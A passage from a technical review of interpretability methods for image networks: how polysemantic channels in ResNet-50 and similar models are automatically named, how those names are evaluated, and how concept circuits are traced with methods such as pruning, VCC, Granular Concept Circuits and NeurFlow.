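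The opposite error occurs when two concepts reach a channel through the same inputs. If the cat-and-car channel feeds a channel in the next layer, cats and cars can produce the same contribution vector there, and no clustering of these vectors will separate them. This could also explain channel 271, whose inputs may detect triangles or may themselves mix dogs and windmills. Dreyer and colleagues suggest clustering whole circuits instead of contributions from one layer, which might separate concepts that had already merged in the layer below. But including lower layers would probably also separate more pictures of the same concept, since their edges and colours differ even if they activate the same object detectors.

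*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) describes cases in language models where similar meanings come from different mechanisms, and others where different meanings come from similar mechanisms. Cho, Roh and Kim cluster by meaning and mechanism together because either one alone can mislead. For image channels, this would mean combining contribution vectors with embeddings of the patches. A channel for dog heads would have different contributions but similar embeddings, and channel 271 would have similar contributions but different embeddings. The combination would identify both channels as doubtful cases, but one would still have to decide how many concepts each has.

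## Automatic naming of what a channel responds to

ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels in its last stage alone, too many to name by hand, so researchers have built methods that name them automatically. Most of these methods give each channel a single name, even if it responds to several things.

### Overlap with labelled regions

The oldest widely used method is Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017. It relies on Broden, a collection of images in which people have labelled the pixels with concepts such as colours, textures, object parts and objects. For each channel, the method enlarges the activation maps to the size of the images and marks the places with the highest 0.5 per cent of activations. It then compares the marked places with the labelled regions by intersection over union, which *CLIP-Dissect* gives as

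$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_i |M_k(x_i) \cap L_c(x_i)|}{\sum_i |M_k(x_i) \cup L_c(x_i)|}.$$

Here $M_k(x_i)$ is the area marked for channel $k$ in image $x_i$, and $L_c(x_i)$ is the area labelled with concept $c$. The channel counts as a detector of the concept if the ratio exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a channel's marked area covers exactly the clocks and the cauliflowers in the collection. If both take up the same number of pixels, the ratio is 0.5 for each concept. If the method keeps only the best match, a difference of a few pixels determines whether it names the channel "clock" or "cauliflower", and a ratio of 0.5 is so far above the threshold that nobody would suspect a missing concept. With $n$ concepts of equal size, the ratio is $1/n$ for each, so a channel that responds to 24 unrelated concepts would still pass the threshold.

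Mu and Andreas addressed this in 2020 with compositional explanations, which replace the single concept with a logical formula. In the example, the formula "clock OR cauliflower" would have a ratio of 1. The number of terms can still exceed the number of concepts, because a formula such as "water OR river" joins two words for nearly the same thing. The number of terms also depends partly on the length the user permits, because allowing longer formulas can't make the best match worse. La Rosa and colleagues fit separate formulas to five activation ranges, for a total of 15 concepts per channel. Oikarinen and Weng object that these concepts interact in complicated ways.

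All these methods can find only concepts that someone has labelled in advance. The search for formulas also takes at least 200 times as long as CLIP-Dissect.

### Captions and word lists

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the fixed list of concepts with free text. Their method, MILAN, starts from the 15 images that activate a channel most, with the active regions marked. Let $E$ stand for this set and $d$ for a possible description. MILAN looks for the description with the highest value of

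$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d),$$

where $p(d \mid E)$ is the probability that a person would describe these regions as $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use $d$ for any channel at all. Two models estimate these probabilities. They learned from 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for 20,000 units in seven networks.

The second term lowers the score of descriptions that would fit almost anything. Hernandez and colleagues set its weight $\lambda$ to 0.2, because a weight of 1 also discouraged common words such as "the" and led to clumsy phrases. The lower weight makes vague descriptions more likely. In an invented example, "objects" has a probability of 0.2 for one channel's images and 0.1 for channels in general, while "dog faces" has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.001. With $\lambda = 1$, "dog faces" scores much higher, because it is 50 times as likely for this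 channel as for channels in general, while "objects" is only twice as likely. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the vaguer "objects" scores higher, at −1.15 compared with −1.61 for "dog faces".

A sentence can describe several concepts, but only if the captioning model detects them. For example, MILAN's description of a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes didn't mention the cupcakes.

CLIP-Dissect names channels without labelled pixels or human descriptions. It takes a probing dataset and a list of candidate phrases, by default the 20,000 most common English words, and uses CLIP to score how well each phrase matches each image. It then computes each channel's average activation on each image and gives the channel the phrase whose scores across the images best fit those activations. Labelling five layers of ResNet-50 takes about four minutes.

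Cosine similarity between the two profiles worked badly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that hardly activate the channel. CLIP-Dissect therefore uses a score much like MILAN's, based on how probable a phrase $t$ is for the set $B$ of strongly activating images:

$$p(t \mid B) = \prod_{x \in B} p(t \mid x).$$

Because the score is a product over the images in $B$, a phrase has to fit all of them to score well. Suppose $B$ contains one clock and one cauliflower. "Digital clock" has a probability of 0.1 for the clock and 0.0001 for the cauliflower, so its score is 0.00001. "Kitchen" has a probability of 0.005 for each, so it scores higher, at 0.000025, even though it describes neither object.

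The default version, SoftWPMI, is less strict. It gives each image a degree of membership $w$ between 0 and 1 and replaces $p(t \mid x)$ with $1 - w + w\,p(t \mid x)$. With $w = 0.9$ for both images, "digital clock" reaches 0.019 and "kitchen" 0.011. The winning phrase, "digital clock", now correctly describes only half of what the channel does.

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, combined captioning with a check on the result. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, has three steps:

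1. It adds crops of the active regions to the probing dataset, so that small details can appear among a channel's top images.
2. One model captions the top images, and a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, reads the captions and proposes five descriptions of what most of them have in common.
3. An image generator draws ten pictures for each proposal. The method ranks the pictures by how strongly they activate the channel and chooses a proposal on the basis of these ranks and of how closely its pictures resemble the original top images.

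The language model's task assumes that there is a common theme. On one channel with no clear single concept, the method fell back on the label "patterned items". Bai and colleagues therefore also tried keeping several of the top proposals and dropping those too similar to the best one. For a channel in the second stage of ResNet-50, this produced three labels: polka dots, metal textures, and textures that are mostly black and white. The last describes a property of the other two, so the three labels can't be counted as three concepts. Captions also tend to leave out purely visual properties such as contrast, and no later step can recover them.

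### The label nearest to an average

SemanticLens, the toolkit whose clarity and polysemanticity scores came up earlier, names channels in a simpler way. Dreyer and colleagues average the CLIP embeddings of a channel's 30 cropped top images into one vector $\vartheta$. They embed a list of possible labels as text and choose the label $t$ with the highest value of

$$\cos(t, \vartheta) - \cos(t_0, \vartheta),$$

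where $t_0$ is the embedding of an empty prompt, such as "an image of a close up of" with nothing after it. The subtraction is meant to remove whatever the prompt's own wording contributes. If the result is below a threshold, such as 0.025, the channel stays unnamed.

When all labels use the same prompts, however, the subtracted value is the same for every label, so it doesn't change which label scores highest, only whether that label passes the threshold. It matters more when someone searches for the channels that encode a given concept, because the value differs from channel to channel.

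For embeddings of length one, the label nearest to the average is the label with the highest average similarity to the images. Channel 1660, for example, responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Suppose half the images show each, the two sets of embeddings are at right angles, and each label matches its own images perfectly. "Digital clock" then has a similarity of 1 to the clocks and 0 to the cauliflowers, which averages 0.5, and "cauliflower" has the same average. A phrase such as "kitchen counter" with a similarity of 0.6 to both groups would beat them. If 20 of the 30 images show clocks, "digital clock" wins with 0.67, and the description omits the cauliflowers.

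A label that lies between two groups is sometimes correct. In one version of ResNet-50, channel 93 responds both to mops and to the Komondor, a dog whose white coat hangs in cords. Dreyer and colleagues describe this as a mop-like concept that the network uses for both classes. A ResNet-50 trained for longer had a channel specific to the Komondor instead. Another channel responds to burritos and to German Shorthaired Pointers, which share a spotted texture. The average embedding looks much the same whether a channel detects a shared texture or mixes two unrelated objects, so the label alone can't distinguish the two cases.

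### Predicting activations from a name

The methods are hard to compare because nobody knows the correct name for most channels. The final layer is an exception, since each of its units stands for a class. On ResNet-50, the average similarity between the generated name and the class name, measured with a sentence-embedding model, was 0.53 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.46 for Describe-and-Dissect, 0.30 for Network Dissection and 0.28 for MILAN. Bai and colleagues consider it unfair to compare methods that choose from a word list with methods that write their own text, since the list may contain the class names. The test is also of little use for judging how well the methods name mixed channels, because each final-layer unit has only one correct name.

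Names can also be compared with human descriptions of hidden units. MILAN did well on this test, which used held-out parts of its own dataset. Bai and colleagues then gave every unit of a ResNet-152 the same label, "depictions", which scored higher on average than all the methods. By one measure, its similarity to the human descriptions was 0.25, against 0.20 for the best method. A high score on this dataset is therefore poor evidence of a good label. Bai and colleagues attribute the result to disagreement among the people who wrote the descriptions.

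Oikarinen and Weng instead test whether a name is enough to predict what the channel does. They use SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate how likely the named concept is to be present in each of 10,000 new images. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the channel's real activations. A stricter version replaces the real activations in the network with the predicted ones and measures how much the classification loss changes. In this ablation score, 1 means the network behaves as before, and 0 means the name is no more useful than the channel's average activation.

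They also propose a form of description that suits the test. A linear explanation predicts the activation on image $x$ as a weighted sum over several concepts:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x).$$

The method adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another concept no longer improves the prediction enough. For channel 136, which responds to snow and dogs, one explanation begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. All three terms relate to snow, so a linear explanation can describe a channel that mixes concepts without showing how many concepts the channel encodes.

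The correlation falls when a name omits some of the concepts a channel responds to. If a channel responds equally to $n$ rare concepts and to nothing else, and the name covers one of them, the correlation is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.71 for two concepts and 0.58 for three. The average for CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 was 0.19. Omitted concepts alone could explain such a low value only if a typical channel responded to about 28 concepts, so much of the shortfall probably has other causes, such as images of one concept activating the channel to very different degrees, or mistakes by SigLIP.

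The model that predicts the activations should not be the one that wrote the name, because the same error could then affect both the name and the predictions. Oikarinen and Weng follow this rule, although one of their methods finds explanations with a different SigLIP model from the one that predicts the activations. They repeated the test with a simulator from another family and got the same ranking. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which studies autoencoder features in vision models, includes a test in which one language model uses captions of image patches both to write the explanations and to predict the activations, so the scores could be too high. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to models that process images and text together, and predicts activations for separate regions of an image instead of the whole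 image.

### Generating pictures from a name

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test a channel's proposed name by giving it to an image generator. They run the generated pictures through the network and compare the channel's activations with those for ordinary photographs. One score is the AUC, the probability that a generated picture activates the channel more than a random photograph does. The other is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the activations for the photographs.

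Kopf and colleagues checked the procedure on class units. In four networks, the correct class names had an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while random class names had an AUC of 0.44 to 0.49. The generated pictures activated the units slightly more than real photographs of the same classes did, but the two distributions of activations overlapped heavily.

The table compares the results of both tests for the last stage of ResNet-50. The generation test covered 50 randomly chosen channels, and the prediction test covered all 2,048. INVERT takes the labels of an annotated dataset and chooses the one whose images the channel's activations best separate from the other images.

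| Method | Prediction: correlation | Prediction: ablation score | Generation: AUC | Generation: difference in activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 | 0.44 | −0.08 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 | – | – |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 | 0.95 | 4.98 |
| INVERT | – | – | 0.96 | 4.62 |
| Linear explanation, from image labels | 0.29 | 0.043 | – | – |
| Linear explanation, from SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 | – | – |

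CLIP-Dissect does excellently in the generation test but poorly in the other, because its names nearly always refer to something that strongly excites the channel but account for little of what the channel does across all images. For example, if the clock-and-cauliflower channel is named "digital clock", the generator draws clocks, which excite the channel more than nearly all photographs do, so the AUC is close to 1. Leaving cauliflowers out of the name barely lowers the AUC, because only about one photograph in a thousand shows one. The generation test therefore detects a wrong name, such as "kitchen counter" for a channel that kitchen counters leave inactive, but not a correct name that is incomplete.

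The linear explanations lead the prediction test by a wide margin, but they had the advantages of using up to ten concepts instead of one and of being trained to predict exactly the kind of activations that the test measures. INVERT has a similar advantage in the generation test, as Kopf and colleagues point out, because it chooses names by AUC. MILAN's low scores may be partly due to the generator, since descriptions such as "similar patterns" are hard to draw, but such descriptions are also of little use to a reader.

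The best ablation score is only 0.073, so replacing a channel with its explanation's predictions preserves little more of the network's behaviour than replacing it with a constant.

Dreyer and colleagues ran a later comparison on five networks, using generated pictures. They computed a channel's average response to pictures of each label on a list, then scored the chosen label from 0 (the weakest response on the list) to 1 (the strongest). The table gives their results for the last stage of a ResNet-50 trained for longer and of VGG-16, an older and simpler network. Paco is a collection of labelled object parts and attributes.

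| Network and list of labels | Random label | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet classes | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50, Broden | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| ResNet-50, Paco | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet classes | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| VGG-16, Broden | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| VGG-16, Paco | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

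No method is best in every case. INVERT does best with class names but falls behind on object parts, where SemanticLens probably benefits from cropping the images. With their best settings, CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.59 over all networks and lists, and SemanticLens averaged 0.54. Both scores depend on these settings. For example, switching to another version of CLIP lowered the SemanticLens average to 0.49.

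Names are less reliable in earlier layers. In the first stage of the ResNet-50, even random labels scored about 0.5, because none of the available labels made much difference to the channels. Kopf and colleagues also found lower scores in earlier layers with every method they tested.

*LINE* (2026) proposes a newer method in which a language model refines a channel's name over several rounds. It uses both tests to compare the resulting names with those from INVERT, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect. Using both makes sense because one mainly detects wrong names, while the other also detects incomplete ones.

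### One description for each cluster

A more direct remedy for mixed channels is to group the examples first and describe each group separately. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. For each unit, PRISM collects 1,000 text excerpts spread evenly over the top 1 per cent of its activations, so that concepts that activate the unit a little less strongly can also appear. It embeds the excerpts and divides them into five clusters with k-means. A large language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then writes a short description of what the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster share.

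The polysemanticity score comes from the descriptions. PRISM embeds all five and averages the cosine similarity over the ten pairs:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j} \cos(s_i, s_j).$$

A low average means the unit is polysemantic. Always using five clusters is less of a problem here than in scores that compare the clusters themselves, because five clusters of one concept should get five similar descriptions. One unit in GPT-2 XL, which an earlier method had marked as possibly monosemantic, got descriptions about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

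Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues tested the descriptions with generated text in place of generated images. On GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85, against 0.64 for an earlier method that writes one description per unit. This favours PRISM, since the best of five attempts will usually beat a single one. The average over all five descriptions was only 0.65. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions between units, the best of five still reached 0.65, slightly more than the earlier method's real descriptions. The fairest comparison is therefore between PRISM's 0.85 and the shuffled 0.65, both for the best of five, and it shows that PRISM's descriptions are clearly better than chance. On autoencoder features the advantage disappeared. In one set PRISM reached 0.54, below the 0.58 of a method with a single description. This would make sense if those features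 already encode one concept each, but scores so close to 0.5 may also mean that neither method described them well.

Existing methods for image networks could be combined to follow the same procedure. Gupta and Kumar's Polysemanticity Index already finds the closest prompts for each cluster, but uses them only to compute a score. The virtual units in PURE and the subunits in DUNE each have their own top images, so any of the naming methods would work on them. In the clock-and-cauliflower example, averaging each cluster separately raises the similarity of the right label from 0.5 to 1, while "kitchen counter" stays at 0.6.

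Comparing the descriptions would also help with channels that respond to one concept in several forms. The clusters of a bell pepper channel might be named "red pepper" and "green pepper", which are close in meaning even though the pictures differ. Comparison would help less with the channel for dog ears and toy windmills, because the separate descriptions "dog ears" and "windmill" would not include the triangular shape they share.

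### Naming by intervention

All the methods so far start from images that activate a channel, so they can name something that often accompanies a concept instead of the concept itself. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, avoid this by activating the feature artificially. They use vision-language models, in which a language model receives an image network's output and can answer questions about a picture. The image networks are transformers, and the features come from sparse autoencoders.

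The researchers feed the model a blank white image. They add the direction of a single feature, multiplied by a constant, at every position in one layer of the image network. Then they ask the language model what it sees. The answer is the feature's description, and the method needs no probing dataset.

Steering alone did worse than showing the language model the five images that activate a feature most. For Gemma 3's features, descriptions from steering had an AUC of 0.68 on generated pictures, compared with 0.79 for those from the top images. Showing the top images while also strengthening the feature raised the AUC to 0.84. Steering improved steadily as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters. Descriptions from the top images also tended to be better when steering independently produced a similar description, so agreement between the two methods can help identify reliable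 names.

Ferrando and colleagues argue that steering avoids a bias towards foreground objects. For one feature, the top images produced the description of a bird on a branch, while steering produced one of dense, intertwining branches. They examined 300 features for which steering had matched the active regions much better than the top images had. In InternVL3, the other model they tested, 125 of these features were described as an animal when the language model saw whole images with the active regions highlighted, but only 19 were when it saw just the active regions. Careful cropping, which SemanticLens and Describe-and-Dissect already do, therefore removes most of this bias. The bias is also probably less common among features in general, because these 300 were the ones on which steering had done best.

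Using steering to name a ResNet-50 channel would require a language model that can read that network's activations. Even with such a model, a mixed channel would be hard to name. If only the cat-and-car channel were raised on a blank image, the later layers would lack the signals from other channels that normally distinguish cats from cars, so the language model might describe a cat, a car or a blend of the two. Steering along the direction of one cluster, with the other channels that usually accompany it, would remove the ambiguity, but it requires splitting the channel first.

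## Finding and describing circuits for single concepts

A channel's name describes what excites it, but not how the network computes the response or how later layers use it. Learning that requires tracing the channel's circuit. *PURE*, by Dreyer and colleagues, traces circuits through just one layer, which is enough to split a channel but not to follow a concept through the network. Tracing over several layers is hard mainly because there are so many connections. In AlexNet, one channel in the third convolutional layer depends on 12,864 kernels, the small grids of weights that each link one channel to one channel in the next layer. Methods for finding circuits differ mainly in how they decide what to leave out, and that decision also affects how many concepts a circuit seems to contain.

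### Deleting the weights a channel does not need

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, delete kernels while changing a channel's responses as little as possible. If $f(\theta; x)$ is the channel's response to image $x$ in the full network, they look for weights $\bar\theta$ that include at most a chosen number of kernels and minimise

$$\sum_i \left| f(\theta; x_i) - f(\bar\theta; x_i) \right|.$$

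The remaining kernels keep their original weights, because further training could create a new way of computing the response instead of isolating the existing one. There are too many possible sets of kernels to try them all, so Hamblin and colleagues score each kernel by the absolute value of activation times gradient, averaged over positions, and keep the kernels with the highest scores.

For the AlexNet channel, 13 of the 12,864 kernels were enough to produce responses that correlated highly with the originals across 2,000 images. The synthetic picture that excites the channel looks complicated, but the strongest path through the 13 kernels apparently just detects a magenta dot at the middle right. Other channels need more kernels. The researchers pruned circuits for all 896 channels in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet. In a version trained to use few weights, every channel's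 responses still had a correlation above 0.99 with the originals after half of the kernels were removed. With fewer kernels, some channels' responses quickly diverged from the originals, while others stayed close with only 0.1 per cent of the kernels.

Pruning can also test whether a mixed channel detects two separate things. One channel in the fifth layer of this AlexNet responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If the two kinds of picture share a subtle property that people overlook, the same kernels should produce both responses. Hamblin and colleagues pruned one circuit to preserve the response to terriers and another to preserve the response to cylinders. As they deleted more kernels, each circuit lost its response to the other kind of picture well before it lost the response it was pruned to preserve. The two circuits used much the same kernels in the first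 layer but diverged after that. As a control, the researchers split the pictures at random, so that each half contained both terriers and cylinders, and pruned a circuit for each half. These two circuits were nearly identical and responded equally well to both halves.

This is good evidence against a single hidden cue, but separate circuits don't always mean separate concepts. Another AlexNet channel responds to concentric circles. Hamblin and colleagues showed the network quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and orientations, and pruned it to find a circuit for each of two orientations. Each circuit still responded to arcs of different sizes but no longer to arcs at other orientations, and the two circuits shared less than a tenth of their kernels. Most people would still say the channel detects one concept, circles.

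### Concepts from examples and from whole classes

*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) starts from a concept rather than a channel. The user provides a few example images, and the method traces how strongly the channels in successive layers depend on each other for those images, again using activations and gradients. The paper's poster describes two tests of the resulting circuit. Circuit pruning removes all its channels, while edge pruning disrupts only the connections between its first two layers. The circuits affect the network's output. However, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) point out in *Granular Concept Circuits* that the method builds a single circuit for all the examples, which merges the concepts they share.

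*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) maps many concepts at once for a whole class, such as "tow truck". The method runs 50 images of the class through the network and divides each image into regions by clustering its activations, first in the last layer and then, within each region, in earlier layers. Next, it runs the regions through the network separately and clusters them across all images. Each cluster centre is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept.

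To connect an earlier concept to a later one, they find the direction $V$ that separates the earlier concept's regions from random images. They then test whether moving a little along $V$ brings the later layer's activations closer to the later concept's centre $q$. With $z$ for the earlier layer's activations and $f(z)$ for the later layer's, the sensitivity is

$$S(x) = -\,\nabla_z \lVert f(z) - q \rVert \cdot V.$$

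(The paper omits the minus sign, but its explanation that positive values mean "closer" requires one.) The connection's weight is the proportion of the later concept's regions for which $S$ is positive. A weight of 1 means that the earlier concept pushes in the right direction for every region, even if only weakly.

In VGG-16, concepts for wheels and patches of asphalt in one layer combine into a concept for a wheel on the road in the next. Across ten classes and three networks, one of them a transformer, the number of concepts per class peaked at about 20 about a third of the way through the network. It fell to two in the last layer, usually the object and its background. This final count may be partly an artefact, because the silhouette coefficient used to choose the number of regions cannot select fewer than two. Kowal and colleagues also tested the concepts by subtracting their directions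 from the activations, which reduced accuracy faster than subtracting random directions.

They used the maps to examine a photograph of a tricycle that ResNet-50 had classified as a rickshaw. The wheels and handlebars were closer to concepts from the tricycle map, but from the second of four layers onwards, the collapsible hood and the background were closer to rickshaw concepts. This suggests where the error arose, although comparing distances does not establish that the hood caused it. The map also does not identify the channels that compute each concept, because its concepts are directions. Kwon and colleagues raise the same objection.

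### Granular Concept Circuits, link by link

Kwon and colleagues build circuits from channels and try to find a separate circuit for each concept in a single query image. They start with root channels. A channel is a root if its response to the query ranks in the top 1 per cent of its responses to all images in the dataset. From each root, they search forward through the network and accept a link to a channel in the next layer if the link passes two tests.

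The first test is whether the later channel depends on the earlier one. They mute the earlier channel $c$ by setting it to zero and measure how much the activation $a_i$ of each later channel falls on the query image:

$$\tilde S_{NS}(c \to i) = \max\!\left(0,\; a_i - a_i^{(c=0)}\right), \qquad S_{NS}(c \to i) = \frac{\tilde S_{NS}(c \to i)}{\sum_k \tilde S_{NS}(c \to k)}.$$

The second quantity is called the Neuron Sensitivity Score. A later channel that becomes more active when $c$ is muted gets a score of zero, so the circuits never include inhibition.

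The second test uses the Semantic Flow Score. If $T_c$ and $T_i$ are the sets of images that activate the two channels most, the score is the fraction of the earlier channel's images that also appear among the later channel's:

$$S_{SF}(c \to i) = \frac{|T_c \cap T_i|}{|T_c|}.$$

Its purpose is to reject links between channels that affect each other but respond to different things.

Both thresholds adapt to the data. For sensitivity, Kwon and colleagues use peaks over threshold, a statistical technique for rare events such as floods. The technique models the scores above a high percentile and sets the threshold from that model. For semantic flow, the threshold is the average score over all channels in the next layer.

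In an invented example, an earlier channel responds to clock faces, the next layer has four channels, and each channel has ten top images. The sensitivity threshold is 0.3.

| Later channel | Fall in activation after muting | Sensitivity | Top images shared | Semantic flow | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round dials | 3.0 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.6 | Accepted |
| Cauliflowers | 2.4 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.1 | Refused |
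| Sky | 0.6 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.1 | Refused |
| Fur | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refused |

The positive falls add up to 6, so the dial channel's sensitivity is 3/6. The average semantic flow is 0.8/4, or 0.2. The cauliflower channel depends strongly on the clock channel but shares too few images with it. Accepted channels become new starting points, and the search continues until it finds no more links. The circuit from one root can therefore branch across many layers.

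The semantic test can be fairly lenient. If most pairs of channels share no top images, the average overlap is close to zero, and a single shared image can be enough to pass. The search procedure also compares each later channel with its immediate predecessor, so the concept can drift. In one ResNet-50 circuit for a peacock, the channels go from broad blue tones through blue scales and textured surfaces to blue patterns on decorative objects. Kwon and colleagues interpret this as the concept being refined, but each step would also pass the test if the concept were gradually changing.

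In ResNet-50, the search moves from block to block, and shortcuts carry each channel straight into the channel with the same number in the next block. Links between same-numbered channels should therefore often score well on both tests, but such a link may mean only that the network passed the signal on unchanged.

### Seventeen circuits for a scoreboard

The method found 17 circuits in ResNet-50 for a photograph of a scoreboard and 11 for a photograph of a window screen. Kwon and colleagues display three of the scoreboard circuits, which they describe as the sky background, flags and a clock. The search is automatic, but the researchers wrote the descriptions by hand after looking at the images that activate the channels.

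To test whether the circuits affect the network's output, they removed the circuits' channels for 100 randomly chosen images and recorded the class score before it was converted to a probability. They compared the results with those from removing the same number of channels, chosen either at random or from outside the circuits.

| Channels removed | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG-19 | MobileNetV3 |
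|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| Circuit channels | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
| Random channels | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
| Channels outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |

On average, removing the circuits lowered the score by 8.6, compared with 2.4 for removing random channels and 1.6 for removing channels from outside the circuits. The paper gives this last figure as 1.74, which doesn't match its own columns. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the circuits are faithful and complete.

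The circuits clearly contain important channels, but the test does not establish these conclusions. Testing faithfulness would require keeping only the circuits and checking that the network still works, and testing completeness would require removing everything else, not just an equal number of other channels. The comparison also favours the circuits because their roots are, by definition, unusually active on the image. Many random channels may already be close to zero, so removing them changes little. A stricter control would remove equally active channels from outside the circuits. A lower class score also does not show that the circuit described as "flags" encodes flags rather than some other part of the scene.

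In another test, Kwon and colleagues removed and added connections in the last block of ResNet-50, starting with the strongest. The class score changed slightly faster when they used the connections that Rajaram and colleagues' method ranks highest. Removing connections from the granular circuits lowered the score more in total, which Kwon and colleagues attribute to these circuits covering more than the features tied to the class label.

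They also asked 33 people to rate the circuits on a scale from 1 to 5. The circuits averaged 3.65 for relevance to the image, 4.0 for coverage of its different concepts, and 4.45 for agreement with what several images had in common. More than 90 per cent of participants found the connections appropriate, and 70 per cent thought that the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than VCC. Relevance may have scored lower because some circuits were for backgrounds, which people did not regard as the subject of the picture. These ratings measure only how plausible the circuits look, since a link between two channels for wheels looks reasonable whether or not the network depends on it.

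The circuits can also help investigate errors. ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Kwon and colleagues measured how the score for the correct class changed when they set each circuit to zero and when they doubled it. The score rose most when they zeroed a circuit whose top images resembled those of soccer balls, and when they doubled one for black objects and features of the dog. Unlike the comparison of distances in the rickshaw example, this is an intervention, although it covers only one photograph. The method can also compare images from different classes. It found that tanks, minibuses and moving vans share a circuit for wheels, and that daisies and peacocks share one for radiating patterns.

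### Groups of channels in NeurFlow

If one channel often has several meanings, the network may rely on several channels together to identify a concept. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses groups of channels as the units of its circuits. It collects the images that the network assigns to a given class and crops them at full, half and quarter size, which yields about 2,500 patches. It then represents each channel's concept by the 50 patches that most activate the channel.

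Next, they look for the channels in the layer below that matter most to this concept. If $V_a$ is the set of top patches for channel $a$, and $V_a^{\overline{S}}$ is the set after removing lower channels $S$, they want the set of at most $\tau$ channels that leaves the smallest overlap:

$$\mathbb{S}_a = \underset{|S| \le \tau}{\arg\min}\; \left| V_a^{\overline{S}} \cap V_a \right|.$$

They call its members core concept neurons and normally set $\tau$ to 16. Since they can't try every combination, they rank the lower channels by integrated gradients. This technique raises a lower channel's activation $x$ from zero to its actual value in $N$ steps and averages the gradient of the upper channel's response $y$ along the way:

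$$T = x \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial\, y\!\left(\tfrac{n}{N}x\right)}{\partial x}.$$

This corrects the error in the earlier example with the wheel, whisker and sky channels, where activation times gradient gave the wheel signal a contribution of 6 instead of 5. With the sky signal held constant, the gradient is 0 until the wheel signal reaches 0.5 and 2 from there to its actual value of 3, so it averages about 1.67. Multiplying this average by 3 gives 5, the actual effect of removing the wheel signal.

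For single lower channels, the correlation between the score and the change in the top patches was above 0.6 in every layer tested. The correlation fell for larger sets of channels, which makes sense because adding up individual effects leaves out interactions between channels.

To form groups, Cao and colleagues cluster each core channel's top patches by their activations in the layer, then cluster the resulting sets of patches across channels. Two channels share a group if each has a set in the same cluster. If one channel responds to petals and stripes and another to petals and leaves, both belong to a group for petals, and the first can also join a group for stripes. A channel that responds to several concepts can therefore belong to several groups, unlike in methods that give each channel one label. The weight between a lower and an upper group is the sum of the weights between their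 channels. Each channel-to-channel weight is the lower channel's score for the relevant set of patches divided by the total size of all core channels' scores.

Cao and colleagues tested the core channels in ResNet-50 and InceptionV1 by removing only those channels and, in a second test, by removing all the other channels in the chosen layers. Removing the core channels from the last layer of InceptionV1 down to one of its late layers reduced accuracy on the chosen classes to nearly zero, while removing random channels had little effect. In the second test, the network kept its accuracy much better with the core channels than with the same number of random ones. The evaluation of Granular Concept Circuits lacks this second test. The results varied when $\tau$ was 4 or 8, but the loss of accuracy became negligible at 20 or 24. Adding 50 per cent more channels to the usual circuits made almost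 no difference in ResNet-50. In InceptionV1, it improved accuracy by 25 per cent in the most demanding case, so the usual circuit had left out useful channels there.

The selected channels also overlap with those found by NeuronMCT, a method that directly selects channels important to the class score. The F1 score, which is 1 for identical sets, was 0.72 for ResNet-50 and 0.79 for InceptionV1. For NeuCEPT, another such method, the scores were only 0.49 and 0.56, respectively. Different definitions of importance can therefore lead to quite different circuits in the same network.

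### Captions for groups and for the links between them

GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, writes the captions for a NeurFlow circuit. One prompt instructs it to list the visual features that a group's patches share and summarise them in one or two sentences. The model must describe only what is visible and may ignore outliers.

GPT-4o uses a second prompt to describe how the group forms from earlier ones. It receives patches of the group and of the groups with the highest weights in the layer below. It lists the common features of each earlier group and matches them, alone or in combination, with features of the later group. The prompt gives the example that curves in several orientations could make a circle. If an earlier group has nothing in common with the later one, the model should report no match. Repeating this through the layers produces a written description of the whole circuit,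 which the paper demonstrates on the class "great white shark".

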